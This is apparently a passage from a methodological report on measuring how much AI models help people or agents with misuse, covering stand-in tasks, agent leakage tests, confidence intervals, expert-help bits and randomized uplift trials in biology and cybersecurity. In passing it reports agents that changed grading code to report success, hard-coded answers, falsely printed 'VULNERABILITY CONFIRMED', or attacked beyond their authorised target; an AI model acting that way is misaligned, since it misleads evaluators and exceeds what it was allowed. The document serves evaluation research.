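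Some tasks may be impossible, which lowers success in every arm and limits how much the arms can differ. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task, and all their runs together solved 239 of the 898 tasks. Impossible tasks can also lead an agent to attack something outside the test. In OpenAI's tests on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Isolating the test environment therefore matters even when the flaw being tested is old and harmless.

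A set-up error can change which step is being tested even when the success check works correctly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and defined success as recovering one administrator credential. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra recovered it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, as Help Net Security reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But a configuration error had let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The check correctly recorded that the Astra models had recovered the credential, but the runs left out part of the attack that the test was supposed to cover. AISI plans to test both starting positions, outside and inside the network, in the next version, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

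### Making a harmless stand-in informative

Tests of software exploits can use real flaws because testers can isolate the computer. In biology and chemistry, the safe option is usually a stand-in task. Solvers should fail at the stand-in for the same reasons they fail at the real task, which matters more than whether the two tasks look alike. For example, a sunken muffin is a good stand-in for a sunken sponge cake because heat and raising agents affect both. A sponge cake that fell on the floor is a poor stand-in because it was ruined for a different reason.

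A stand-in task should match the real subtask in several ways. The relevant information should be about as hard to find, because if every textbook explains the stand-in, the baseline will be too high and the measured uplift too small. Solvers should learn about their mistakes about as quickly, since someone who sees a failure at once can correct it without help. The stand-in should also require comparable manual skill and equipment, or the test will exaggerate how much a good answer can achieve.

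OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, which Turner also quotes, shows how hard it is to match every condition of real misuse. In a simulation by Sequitur Research, the model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms and design tests to validate the results, a project that would take weeks in a laboratory. It had to operate instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. Using benign organisms made the task safe, and its length made it more realistic than a question-and-answer test. However, the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so success would be weak evidence of what a novice could do in a makeshift laboratory.

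Stand-ins also can't measure refusals, because a model may complete a harmless task but decline the harmful one. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2 per cent of cases, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The result on a stand-in is best read as an estimate of the uplift that would remain if safeguards failed.

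One fairly easy check is to give the stand-in to people whose ability is already known. If experienced practitioners do no better than beginners, the task probably isn't measuring the intended skill. Passing this check still wouldn't justify applying the result to very different targets. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), Brumley warns about his own benchmark that success against Chrome doesn't necessarily carry over to a web application.

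### Partial credit and limits on effort

When hardly anyone completes a step, a pass-or-fail endpoint can't distinguish a solver who nearly succeeded from one who never started. Partial credit can, and Lee and Brumley's stages are a good example because each has its own automatic check. But partial credit can also make very different solvers look similar. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that, with occasional human hints, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points out of 16 and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, a ratio of 1.8. Mythos gained full control on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two, a ratio of more than ten.

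Points are even harder to interpret when the items don't build on one another. In LabBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 50 per cent on a task where it got the central decision wrong, and 40 per cent on another where it got the decision right after a hint. Averaging the two scores would give more credit for the failure. For misuse uplift, it seems best to make completing the step the main endpoint and use partial credit to explain where solvers stopped.

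Time limits can also hide ability. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per task. When they extended the limit to six hours for two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well past two hours. In AISI's simulation, the median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. With a two-hour limit, at least half of those successful runs would have counted as failures.

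Lee and Brumley instead allow 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. They argue that a time limit penalises models whose provider is slow that day, and note that the number of turns models completed within ExploitGym's two hours varied roughly eightfold. A turn limit is a reasonable way to compare agents, although one model may do far more thinking in a turn than another. It doesn't work for people, who have no natural equivalent of a turn.

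The time limit can also determine whether a test detects uplift. If the bakers with the sunken cakes had a year instead of a week, perhaps 90 per cent of both groups would fix them. The 35-point difference in success would disappear, even though the answers had saved some bakers months of work. Testers should therefore record when each solver succeeds and base the main time limit on how long a real attacker could keep trying.

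Evaluators also need to decide how many attempts to allow. On a benchmark for working out how a program functions without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 per cent of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four, according to OpenAI. The higher figure is relevant if an attacker can see which attempt worked and can easily try again. If a failed attempt would use up scarce materials or alert the defenders, the first-attempt figure is more realistic.

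### Fixing the endpoint before seeing the data

Each of these choices lets a researcher pick the more striking result afterwards, even unintentionally. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Mythos Preview captured only 8 per cent more flags than GPT-5.5 but had 31 per cent more successes under the stricter rule. Before the first solver starts, testers can prevent this by writing down the main endpoint, the pass mark, the limits on time and attempts, and who will do the checking. They can still report other measures as secondary results. If the pass mark turns out to be unworkable, testers can limit the damage by changing it before anyone knows which results belong to which arm, as Hong and colleagues did.

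The written plan should also specify how to score refusals and runs that go wrong. An infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs in AISI's simulation, so its success rate was 11 out of 11 or 11 out of 12, depending on whether that run counts. The difference hardly matters here, but it would in a small trial where most solvers fail. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks. Those refusals would count as failures in a test of what the model will do, but they are weak evidence of what it can do.

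Finally, testers need to decide how large a gain would be worrying. OpenAI calls the simulated laboratory test of GPT-6.2 Astra exploratory and acknowledges that it has no such threshold yet, which is acceptable for a first trial of a new method. If the company later wants to use the test to decide on a release, it will have to set the threshold before it tests the next model.

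## Testing with an AI agent

AI agents are the most convenient solvers because they can attempt a subtask dozens of times and retain nothing from earlier attempts if the tester resets everything between runs. The same agent can therefore serve in both arms of the test, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the agent. This means recording the version of the model, the tools, the scaffold (the software that gives the model its instructions and connects it to the tools) and a budget of time, money or text for each run.
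2. Measure the baseline by running the agent several times on every subtask without the other model's answers.
3. Add the collected answers to the agent's context, which is the text it can read while it works. Every run gets the same text.
4. Run the agent again, the same number of times and with everything else unchanged.
5. Compare the success rates and give the difference with a confidence interval.

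METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI agents, advised evaluators to use the highest-performing version of the model and scaffold they have. In a leakage test, the solver represents the attacker, so evaluators should instead use the best model and scaffold that an attacker could run without safeguards.

A generous budget can hide a gain, just as a year-long time limit would for the bakers. In a later note, METR (2026) treats an agent's score as a function of its spending. Testers can likewise plot both arms' scores against spending instead of relying on a single cut-off.

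In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) ran a harmless test of this kind. An agent managed two workers in Cairo, played by another language model, and tried to get them to assemble as many USB desk lamps as possible. GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per run without the note described here, and 9.2 with it. The note was one page on where to buy parts and who could wire them. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 2.2 to 4.6 with the same note. Ahmed and Khalil had revised the note after watching Sol's mistakes, so it may have suited Sol better. A leakage test would have the same bias if testers kept refining the set of answers until one particular solver succeeded.

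Giving an agent more information doesn't always raise its success rate. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), one agent's exploit rate on 50 matched tasks was 24 per cent without a description of the software flaw and 20 per cent with one, a difference of only two tasks. *AgentCyberRange* supplies hints in stages. The first level of hints raised the best success rate on web attacks by about 12 percentage points but didn't change the rate for attacks deeper inside a network. The second level raised that rate by about 13 points.

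### How much sixty runs can show

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 60 runs at baseline and in 21 of 60 with the answers. The success rates are 10 and 35 per cent, a difference of 25 points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 60 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 60) ≈ 0.073

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 39 points. The answers seem to have helped.

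That calculation treats the 60 runs in each arm as 60 separate pieces of evidence. But suppose the tester had only six subtasks and ran each of them ten times per arm:

| Subtask | Successes at baseline | Successes with the answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 points |
| B | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 80 points |
| C | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60 points |
| D, E and F | 0 of 10 each | 0 of 10 each | 0 points each |
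| Total | 6 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 25 points |

Runs on the same subtask tend to succeed or fail together, so they aren't independent evidence about subtasks in general. Almost all of the gain comes from B and C. If we treat each subtask as one observation, the same totals give six differences with a mean of 25 points and a 95 per cent interval from about −12 to 62, which includes zero.

If a claim is only about these six subtasks, the interval is roughly 15 to 35 points, because the choice of subtasks then adds no uncertainty. Most readers will want to know about similar subtasks that the tester didn't try, and the wide interval is the right one for that. Testers can narrow the wide interval more by adding subtasks than by repeating the same six.

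Real agents produce results as lopsided as the invented ones. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its baseline runs. It may still have been able to solve some of them, since an agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43 per cent chance of failing it eight times in a row. Modified versions of the agent later solved seven of the 83 tasks, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs, which the paper attributes to luck. Someone testing for leakage could easily mistake a rare success of this kind for an effect of the answers.

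A long run of failed tests is also less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can rerun an agent too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails ten test runs at each of four successive steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, we can be 97.5 per cent confident that its chance of completing all four steps stays below 1 per cent for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same assurance holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at any step in real use than it was in the test.

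### From judged output to checked results

An early measurement of this kind came from Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Their set-up resembled the one that Brown and colleagues later used, with a weak but willing solver and a stronger, guarded model. They measured four outcomes and didn't check any of them by running the result. The figures for code and scripts are for the pairs of models behind their headline results:

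| Outcome | Who decided whether it succeeded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | GPT-4, by reading the code | About 3% at most for either model alone, 43% together |
| Scripts for hacking | GPT-4, by reading the script | 11% at most alone, 22% together |
| Images with nudity | The researchers, without knowing how each image was made | 2–12% alone, 14–54% together, depending on the scene |
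| Tweets that worsen a reader's opinion of a politician | GPT-4, playing the reader | An improvement of 5% for one reader and 33% for two at once |

Jones and colleagues explain that expert labels for all 12,000 code outputs would have cost too much, and that even some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. They expect the result to hold because the jump was so large and they never tuned anything to raise the judge's scores. This is a reasonable defence of the direction of the effect, but its exact size is less certain. GPT-4 may have scored tidy but faulty code from a stronger model too highly, which would have inflated only the assisted arm's results. The size also depends on which weak model is used. With help from Claude 3 Opus, the five weak models gained between 4 and 39 points on the code task, and the 43 per cent comes from the one that gained most.

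In later work, Brown and colleagues found harder tasks but returned to multiple choice, while the newer exploit benchmarks run what the agent produces. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), once the agent has finished, hidden programs check whether it completed the task and whether a specified harm occurred. The benchmark covers agents that cause harm while carrying out innocent requests, but a leakage test could use the same two checks. The agent's own account can't replace them. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) describes an agent whose submitted proof printed "VULNERABILITY CONFIRMED" in response to what looked like failures.

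### Bits of expert help

Partial credit is one way to tell how close a failing agent came to success. Another is to measure how much help the agent needs from an expert to finish, which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues explain and test this method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024).

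At each step the agent produces several candidates for its next action, and the tester sorts them from the most to the least probable according to the model. An expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. If that is candidate number i, the expert has supplied

log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

of help, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The top candidate costs 1 bit, the next one 2.6 and the tenth 6.8. The formula assumes that candidate i is the right one with probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1, and in information theory an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. The total over all steps then gives an estimate of the agent's chance of finishing alone:

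P(success) ≈ 2^(−total bits)

For example, if an agent needs the first, third and first candidates at three successive steps, it has used 1 + 3.6 + 1 = 5.6 bits, so its estimated chance of success is 1 in 48.

This unit is useful because each bit of help an agent no longer needs doubles its estimated chance of success. Phuong and colleagues used it to measure an agent's own ability, but it could also measure leakage. If an agent needs 12 bits of expert help at baseline and 7 after reading the collected answers, the answers replaced 5 bits of help and raised the estimated chance of success 32-fold. Testers who can measure both success rates directly don't need the expert. For example, a rise from 10 to 35 per cent is a factor of 3.5, or 1.8 bits.

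The estimates are badly wrong. Højmark and colleagues ran agents 100 times on each of ten harmless tasks to find the true success rates, then had an expert guide three runs of each. The expert method's estimate was too low for every task. On a task that only required the agent to keep doubling a number, the agent succeeded in 96 per cent of runs, but the estimate was 0.4 per cent. On the hardest task, the agent succeeded in 3 per cent of runs and the estimate was 0.8 per cent, which wrongly made it look easier than the doubling task.

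This happens because even the top candidate counts as a full bit, however obvious the step. The doubling task had eight parts, so it needed at least eight bits, and eight bits correspond to a 0.4 per cent chance of success. Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula could convert bits into success rates. Adding trivial steps to the end of an easy task could raise its bit count to that of a hard task, but the agent would still solve it almost every time.

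Comparing the same subtask with and without the answers would avoid part of this problem, because the bits counted for obvious steps cancel out if both runs have equally many such steps. But if the answers shorten the route, each step saved would count as a bit in their favor, even if the step is trivial. Expert-help bits therefore seem useful for ranking different sets of answers by how close they bring an agent to finishing the same subtask, but much less useful for estimating how likely the agent is to finish.

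### Why an agent passed or failed

A success rate doesn't show how an agent completed a task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should also study the logs, the records of what the agent read, did and submitted. They collect cases in which agents found the answers to cybersecurity puzzles on blogs, submitted hard-coded solutions or changed the grading code so that it reported success. In a leakage test, shortcuts like these usually raise the baseline and leave less room for a gain. They can also create a false gain if the added answers happen to steer the agent towards a shortcut.

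Some shortcuts, such as exploiting a different flaw, would work just as well for a real attacker, while others, such as finding an answer key the tester left within reach, exist only in the test. Kirgis and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent would still succeed after a small change to the environment, which is hard to answer without seeing how the agent succeeded.

Agents also fail because of poor tooling. In some of the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10 per cent. For their own case study, they examined a test in which agents act as an airline's customer service staff. They searched for tasks that almost no agent solved or on which the more capable agents did worse, had language models judge the full logs, and checked each task by hand.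 Half of the 50 tasks had faulty data, grading errors, ambiguous instructions or answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. When they removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

The average agent reliably solved about ten tasks both before and after the correction. Its score doubled because the number of tasks halved. Discarding impossible tasks would have this effect, but so would discarding sound tasks that were merely hard, so the correction's validity depends on the quality of the manual checks.

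The same question arises for subtasks D, E and F in the invented example. If they are broken, the true comparison is 6 of 30 against 21 of 30, a gain of 50 points instead of 25. If they are only difficult, 25 is correct. Testers should settle this before they know how removing a subtask would change the result. If a language model labels the logs, they should compare its labels with human ones on logs they didn't use to write its instructions, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend. They should also count each behaviour separately in successful and failed runs, because shortcuts that occur only in failed runs haven't inflated the score.

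Refusals can also distort the comparison, as they did for one solver that Brown and colleagues tested. Some solvers refuse openly, while others just stop engaging. To separate willingness from information, Jones and colleagues ran a control in which the weak model, Llama 2 70B, worked through the same stages without help. It refused 46 per cent of the code tasks when asked outright but only 3 per cent when it worked in stages alone. Its success rate rose only from 2.0 to 3.3 per cent, so fewer refusals can't explain the rise to 43 per cent with the stronger model's help. A simpler solution is to use a solver without refusal training, as an attacker probably would, and report any remaining refusals for each arm.

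### When the solver catches up

A newer solver may already know what the answers contain. If next year's open-weight agent succeeds in 35 per cent of runs alone and 36 per cent with the old set of answers, the measured leakage will have fallen from 25 points to 1, even though the answers are the same. An attacker would then be as likely to succeed without the answers as this year's attacker is with them. A developer who published only the difference could present this as progress in safety.

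In tests by Brown and colleagues, four open-weight solvers all scored between 81 and 88 per cent on the hard biology questions when given answers from Gemini 2.5. The measured uplift, which ranged from 12 to 47 points, therefore depended almost entirely on each solver's baseline score without those answers.

Testers should therefore publish both success rates as well as the difference. As with web search, it makes sense to keep a fixed baseline alongside a current one. Testers can do this by keeping a copy of an old open-weight solver, with its scaffold and tools, and running it on every new set of answers. A company-hosted model would be a poor choice because the company can withdraw it. If the current solver's baseline has risen sharply, the danger now comes mostly from the solver, and withholding the answers would do little to reduce it.

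A high baseline can also be misleading. Kirgis and colleagues mention web-browsing agents that found the benchmark's own dataset online, and a newer model may have been trained on published subtasks. Including a few unpublished subtasks would help show how much of the baseline reflects knowledge of the field rather than access to the test.

### What an agent can stand in for

Tests of attacks on computer systems can use an agent directly, because an attacker could run the same one. In biology and chemistry, the agent takes the place of a person. Brown and colleagues call a weak model a cheap but imperfect substitute for a non-expert. It is good enough to compare many sets of answers and find those that contain something a solver can use.

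The most obvious limitation of an AI agent is that it can't do physical work. Before building their simulation, Ahmed and Khalil had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two real workers in Cairo over five shifts, and the workers finished two lamps. In the simulation, a model grades each lamp by judging from its parts and connections whether it would light. This is probably adequate for a desk lamp, since the only two lights that anyone powered in the real trial both worked. It would be a poor test of laboratory work, where people can follow correct instructions and still fail.

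Simulated people also make different mistakes from real people. When Ahmed and Khalil let the model choose its workers' mistakes, all nine were late reports or detours of a few minutes. The real workers had misread instructions and changed their route without telling anyone. Ahmed and Khalil had to use a program to impose such errors at random, at close to the rates they had counted. Nobody has a comparable count for novices attempting a harmful procedure. *BEAGLE* (2026), a system that simulates students, treats a solve rate near 100 per cent as a sign that the simulation is too competent, because real beginners often run out of time. Larger models may not solve the problem. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) put ten models through 12 published experiments on people and found limited and inconsistent agreement with the human results. Neither larger models nor simple combinations of models reliably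 improved that agreement.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when an effect on models can substitute for an effect on people. The model's outcome must capture everything through which the intervention affects people, and the relationship between model and human outcomes must stay the same from old cases to new ones. In data from experiments by the website Upworthy, raw model outputs recovered only 39 per cent of the human effect. Calibration against human results closed the gap, but Persson and colleagues stress that nobody can verify that these conditions hold for a new intervention without human outcomes. Bench work seems likely to violate the first condition, because a tip about handling equipment could help a novice a great deal but make no difference to an agent that handles none.

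For the same reason, a novice may gain more than an agent does. The agent benefits from reading every answer carefully, but it may gain nothing from a textbook explanation that a novice badly needs. A large gain for the agent on a text-based step is a good reason to run a trial with people, but zero gain is only a weak reason to skip one.

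## Testing with people in randomized trials

A randomized trial randomly assigns volunteers to work with or without access to a model. This keeps either group from being systematically more talented or patient, so a large enough gap between their results is evidence that the model caused it. But these trials take months to prepare, and very few have taken place in a laboratory.

### The Active Site trial

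The trial that Hong and colleagues describe took place at Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 novices were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. Half of them came from biological fields, so "novice" refers more to their lab experience than to their knowledge of biology. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

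Before random assignment, all participants received four hours of training in using language models. Staff then taught them laboratory safety and nothing else. Participants received only an objective for each task and had to find a protocol, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the assessors who judged their work did not. Each participant submitted samples under a secret code, and the assessors received them in batches that mixed the two groups. Before the participants started, the researchers registered their main endpoint, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Anyone who dropped out counted as a failure.

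Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core sequence. The results for the separate tasks were more favourable to the models:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
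| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage from using the models. The P value for the core sequence was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. The P value for keeping cells alive was 0.059, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. A two-sided test, which also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, would give a value closer to 0.1.

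The evidence for a real effect on this task is somewhat stronger than that P value suggests. The model group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of the internet group (P = 0.025). Randomization protects this comparison less well because participants chose whether to keep attending, but the groups lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12). The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a lucky result. A modest gain on this task seems likely, though far from certain.

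### Why nine successes settle so little

The trial had 153 participants but only nine successes on its main endpoint, and the number of successes largely determines how precise a ratio can be. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

where a and b are the numbers of successes and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76, this comes to 0.65, and the 95 per cent interval stretches from the estimate divided by 3.6 to the estimate multiplied by 3.6. (Hong and colleagues used a slightly different method, hence the somewhat narrower interval in the table.) For keeping cells alive, the same participants produced 53 and 42 successes. The standard error is then 0.13 and the factor is only 1.3. If two more people in the model group had finished the core sequence, the ratio would have jumped from 0.79 to 1.18.

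The trial could therefore have missed a real effect. The researchers chose its size assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would finish. Because so few finished, they calculate that the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the share finishing from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

The trial does rule out some effects. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the success rates runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, which excludes the gain of about 22 points that the researchers had planned for. More than a doubling remains possible only because the success rate was so low that doubling it would add few points. The result therefore offers some reassurance about how many extra novices would succeed under these conditions, but very little if the ratio of the two rates is used to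 multiply a much lower real-world success rate.

The pooled estimate, a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, comes from analysing all five tasks together. The analysis assumes that the effect of access varies between tasks around a common average and that some participants are better than others at every task, so tasks with many successes can inform the estimates for tasks with few. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, the same analysis gave a 1.32-fold gain, even though fewer people in the model group had finished it.

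Borrowing evidence across tasks is reasonable if models help with all five in similar ways. The DNA task gives some reason to doubt that they do. Models often supplied wrong sequences and materials for it, and participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without but got the request right at a similar rate. Participants with models did tend to get further through the intermediate steps, which supports a modest benefit. But the researchers designed the pooled analysis after low completion rates had become a problem, so its estimate is more useful for planning the next trial than for confirming that models help.

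### What ten people can show

The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues was far smaller. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience in laboratory biology tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

The difference between the groups depends on which attempts and tests are counted. Three people with ChatGPT and one without succeeded on the first attempt, but after the second the totals were four and three. An instrument then detected the intended product in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without. One person in each group had passed the checks on all three days but had no detectable product, so the daily checks did not always predict the final result.

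Chance alone could easily produce any of these gaps. If ChatGPT made no difference, a result at least as favourable to it as three against one would occur about 26 per cent of the time. With five people in each group, a gap had to be at least four people to reach the usual threshold for significance, so the study could have detected only a very large effect.

A study of this size can still show how a model helps or gets in the way, including problems that a success rate would not reveal. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none, and many found the voice and video distracting. The o1 model seemed to fix the red-button problem, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down.

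Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for rich description and that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for them, because people and circumstances vary too much. This goes too far, because variation between people is the reason to randomize more of them, and the larger trial did rule out big absolute gains under its conditions. Their own rule of thumb also supports larger groups. They suggest that the number of people with AI access should be about the inverse of the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure, which means at least 100 people if that probability is 1 per cent. Even with 100 people, the trial would have a 37 per cent chance of missing a kind of success that occurs in 1 per cent of people.

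Their advice on choosing a task is more persuasive. The pilot's task was too easy to separate the groups, since most people without ChatGPT eventually completed its steps with some help. Finding a task that is realistic and hard enough would require running many volunteers through candidate protocols. They propose keeping a realistic task and making it harder with a time limit or obstacles that are hard to diagnose. They also recommend dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that every participant provides data on every segment.

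### Trials that end with a written plan

Most human uplift trials on biological and chemical weapons end with a written plan, which takes days, while laboratory work takes weeks. OpenAI and RAND published early examples in 2024. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanies the model, describes trials with biologists. Its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes one with chemists.

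| Trial | People | Baseline | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Internet | Experts, on five measures | Small gains, not significant |
| RAND, two models (2024) | 36, from novices to experts | Internet | Experts | One model slightly below baseline, one slightly above, neither significantly |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Groups of 8 to 10 | Basic internet | Deloitte, with a detailed rubric | Higher scores and fewer critical failures |
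| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (2026) | 12 PhD-level biologists with the model, 6 without | Internet | 96-point rubric with 18 critical items | Significantly better protocols, none complete |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 (2026) | 7 chemists with doctorates with the model, 3 without | Internet | External experts | Moderate uplift |

The two trials from 2024 differed in whether the models had safeguards in place. OpenAI gave its participants a version of GPT-4 that would answer direct questions about pathogens, and concluded that it provided "at most a mild uplift", as the newsletter article *Uplift* recounts. RAND's participants used public versions of the models and had trouble with refusals. A null result with safeguards in place is weak evidence about how much the same model would help without them. Both trials also used models that are now long out of date.

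By 2025 the results had changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic, though it apparently left out older work such as OpenAI's. Participants in Anthropic's trial had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources and Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic says it chose the internet for comparison because it is the most easily accessible alternative. People with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes, according to an Anthropic passage quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also described performance as significantly better than with earlier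 models. The trial had only about ten people per group, but it contributed to Anthropic's decision to adopt the stricter safeguards.

Anthropic's later trials moved from that general threat to people with doctorates. For Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists without a background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The rubric had 18 critical items, and a mistake on any one would make the whole procedure fail. People with Mythos Preview made 4.3 such mistakes on average. They earned about 64 per cent of the available credit, 1.7 times the internet group's 37 per cent.

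Yet nobody in any group wrote a complete protocol. If a single fatal error makes a plan a failure, the success rate was zero both with and without the model. Judging by the score, the model brought people closer to a working protocol, but they still had some way to go. Anthropic had set its threshold for a notable result at an average below 1.8 critical failures, and the group using the model averaged well above that.

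In this trial, the model working alone as an agent averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs, slightly fewer than people using it, so even biologists with doctorates added little or nothing to the finished text. People with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, while people with the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial. The older model is unlikely to have been better at this. Each group had only ten people, and the earlier group had four days to use its 16 hours while the later group had three, so differences of about one failure between separate trials probably mean little.

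The newest of these cards has the smallest control group. Three chemists worked with the internet only and seven worked with Mythos 5. The card reports "significant uplift" over the control group but gives no scores for either group. With groups this small, chance is hard to rule out. For example, if the model made no difference and five of the ten chemists passed a test, all five would be in the Mythos 5 group about 8 per cent of the time.

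Some of the trials in these cards have no control group. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan catastrophic scenarios, and five teams of three did so with Mythos 5. Graders found serious gaps in every plan. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but these were impressions, and there were no plans from similar teams working without the model to compare theirs with.

Anthropic's strongest signal for Mythos 5 came from a harmless exercise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, designed strategies to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but every team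 used the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large the advantage would have been without it. If the six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

Reliance on such small studies seems to be growing. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later Anthropic system card, says that models keep reaching the top of the formal tests, so judgements about the most serious biological risks depend increasingly on red-teaming, uplift trials and surveys. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* warns that the human evaluations behind that card may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It also objects that no outside party checked the conclusion. An outside check matters more when a developer relies on a few experts' opinions, because other people can't rerun those as they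 could a benchmark.

### Trials in cybersecurity

Very few public trials have measured how much a model helps people attack computer systems. Meta reported one study in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. Sixty-two employees, half of them with experience in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge with the internet and then a different challenge with the internet and a model. Neither group did significantly better with the model. However, everyone used the model second, so practice, fatigue or a difference between the challenges could have hidden an effect or produced a false one. Giving a random half of the participants the model first would have dealt with most of these problems.

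Cybersecurity has few such trials, probably because developers can measure the danger without recruiting anyone when an AI agent can write an exploit by itself. But an agent's score doesn't show how much an untrained person could achieve by directing the agent, or whether a skilled attacker and an agent together outperform either alone. These questions could be easier to test in cybersecurity than in biology, because success is easier to check and an attempt may take hours instead of weeks.

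### What could push the results up or down

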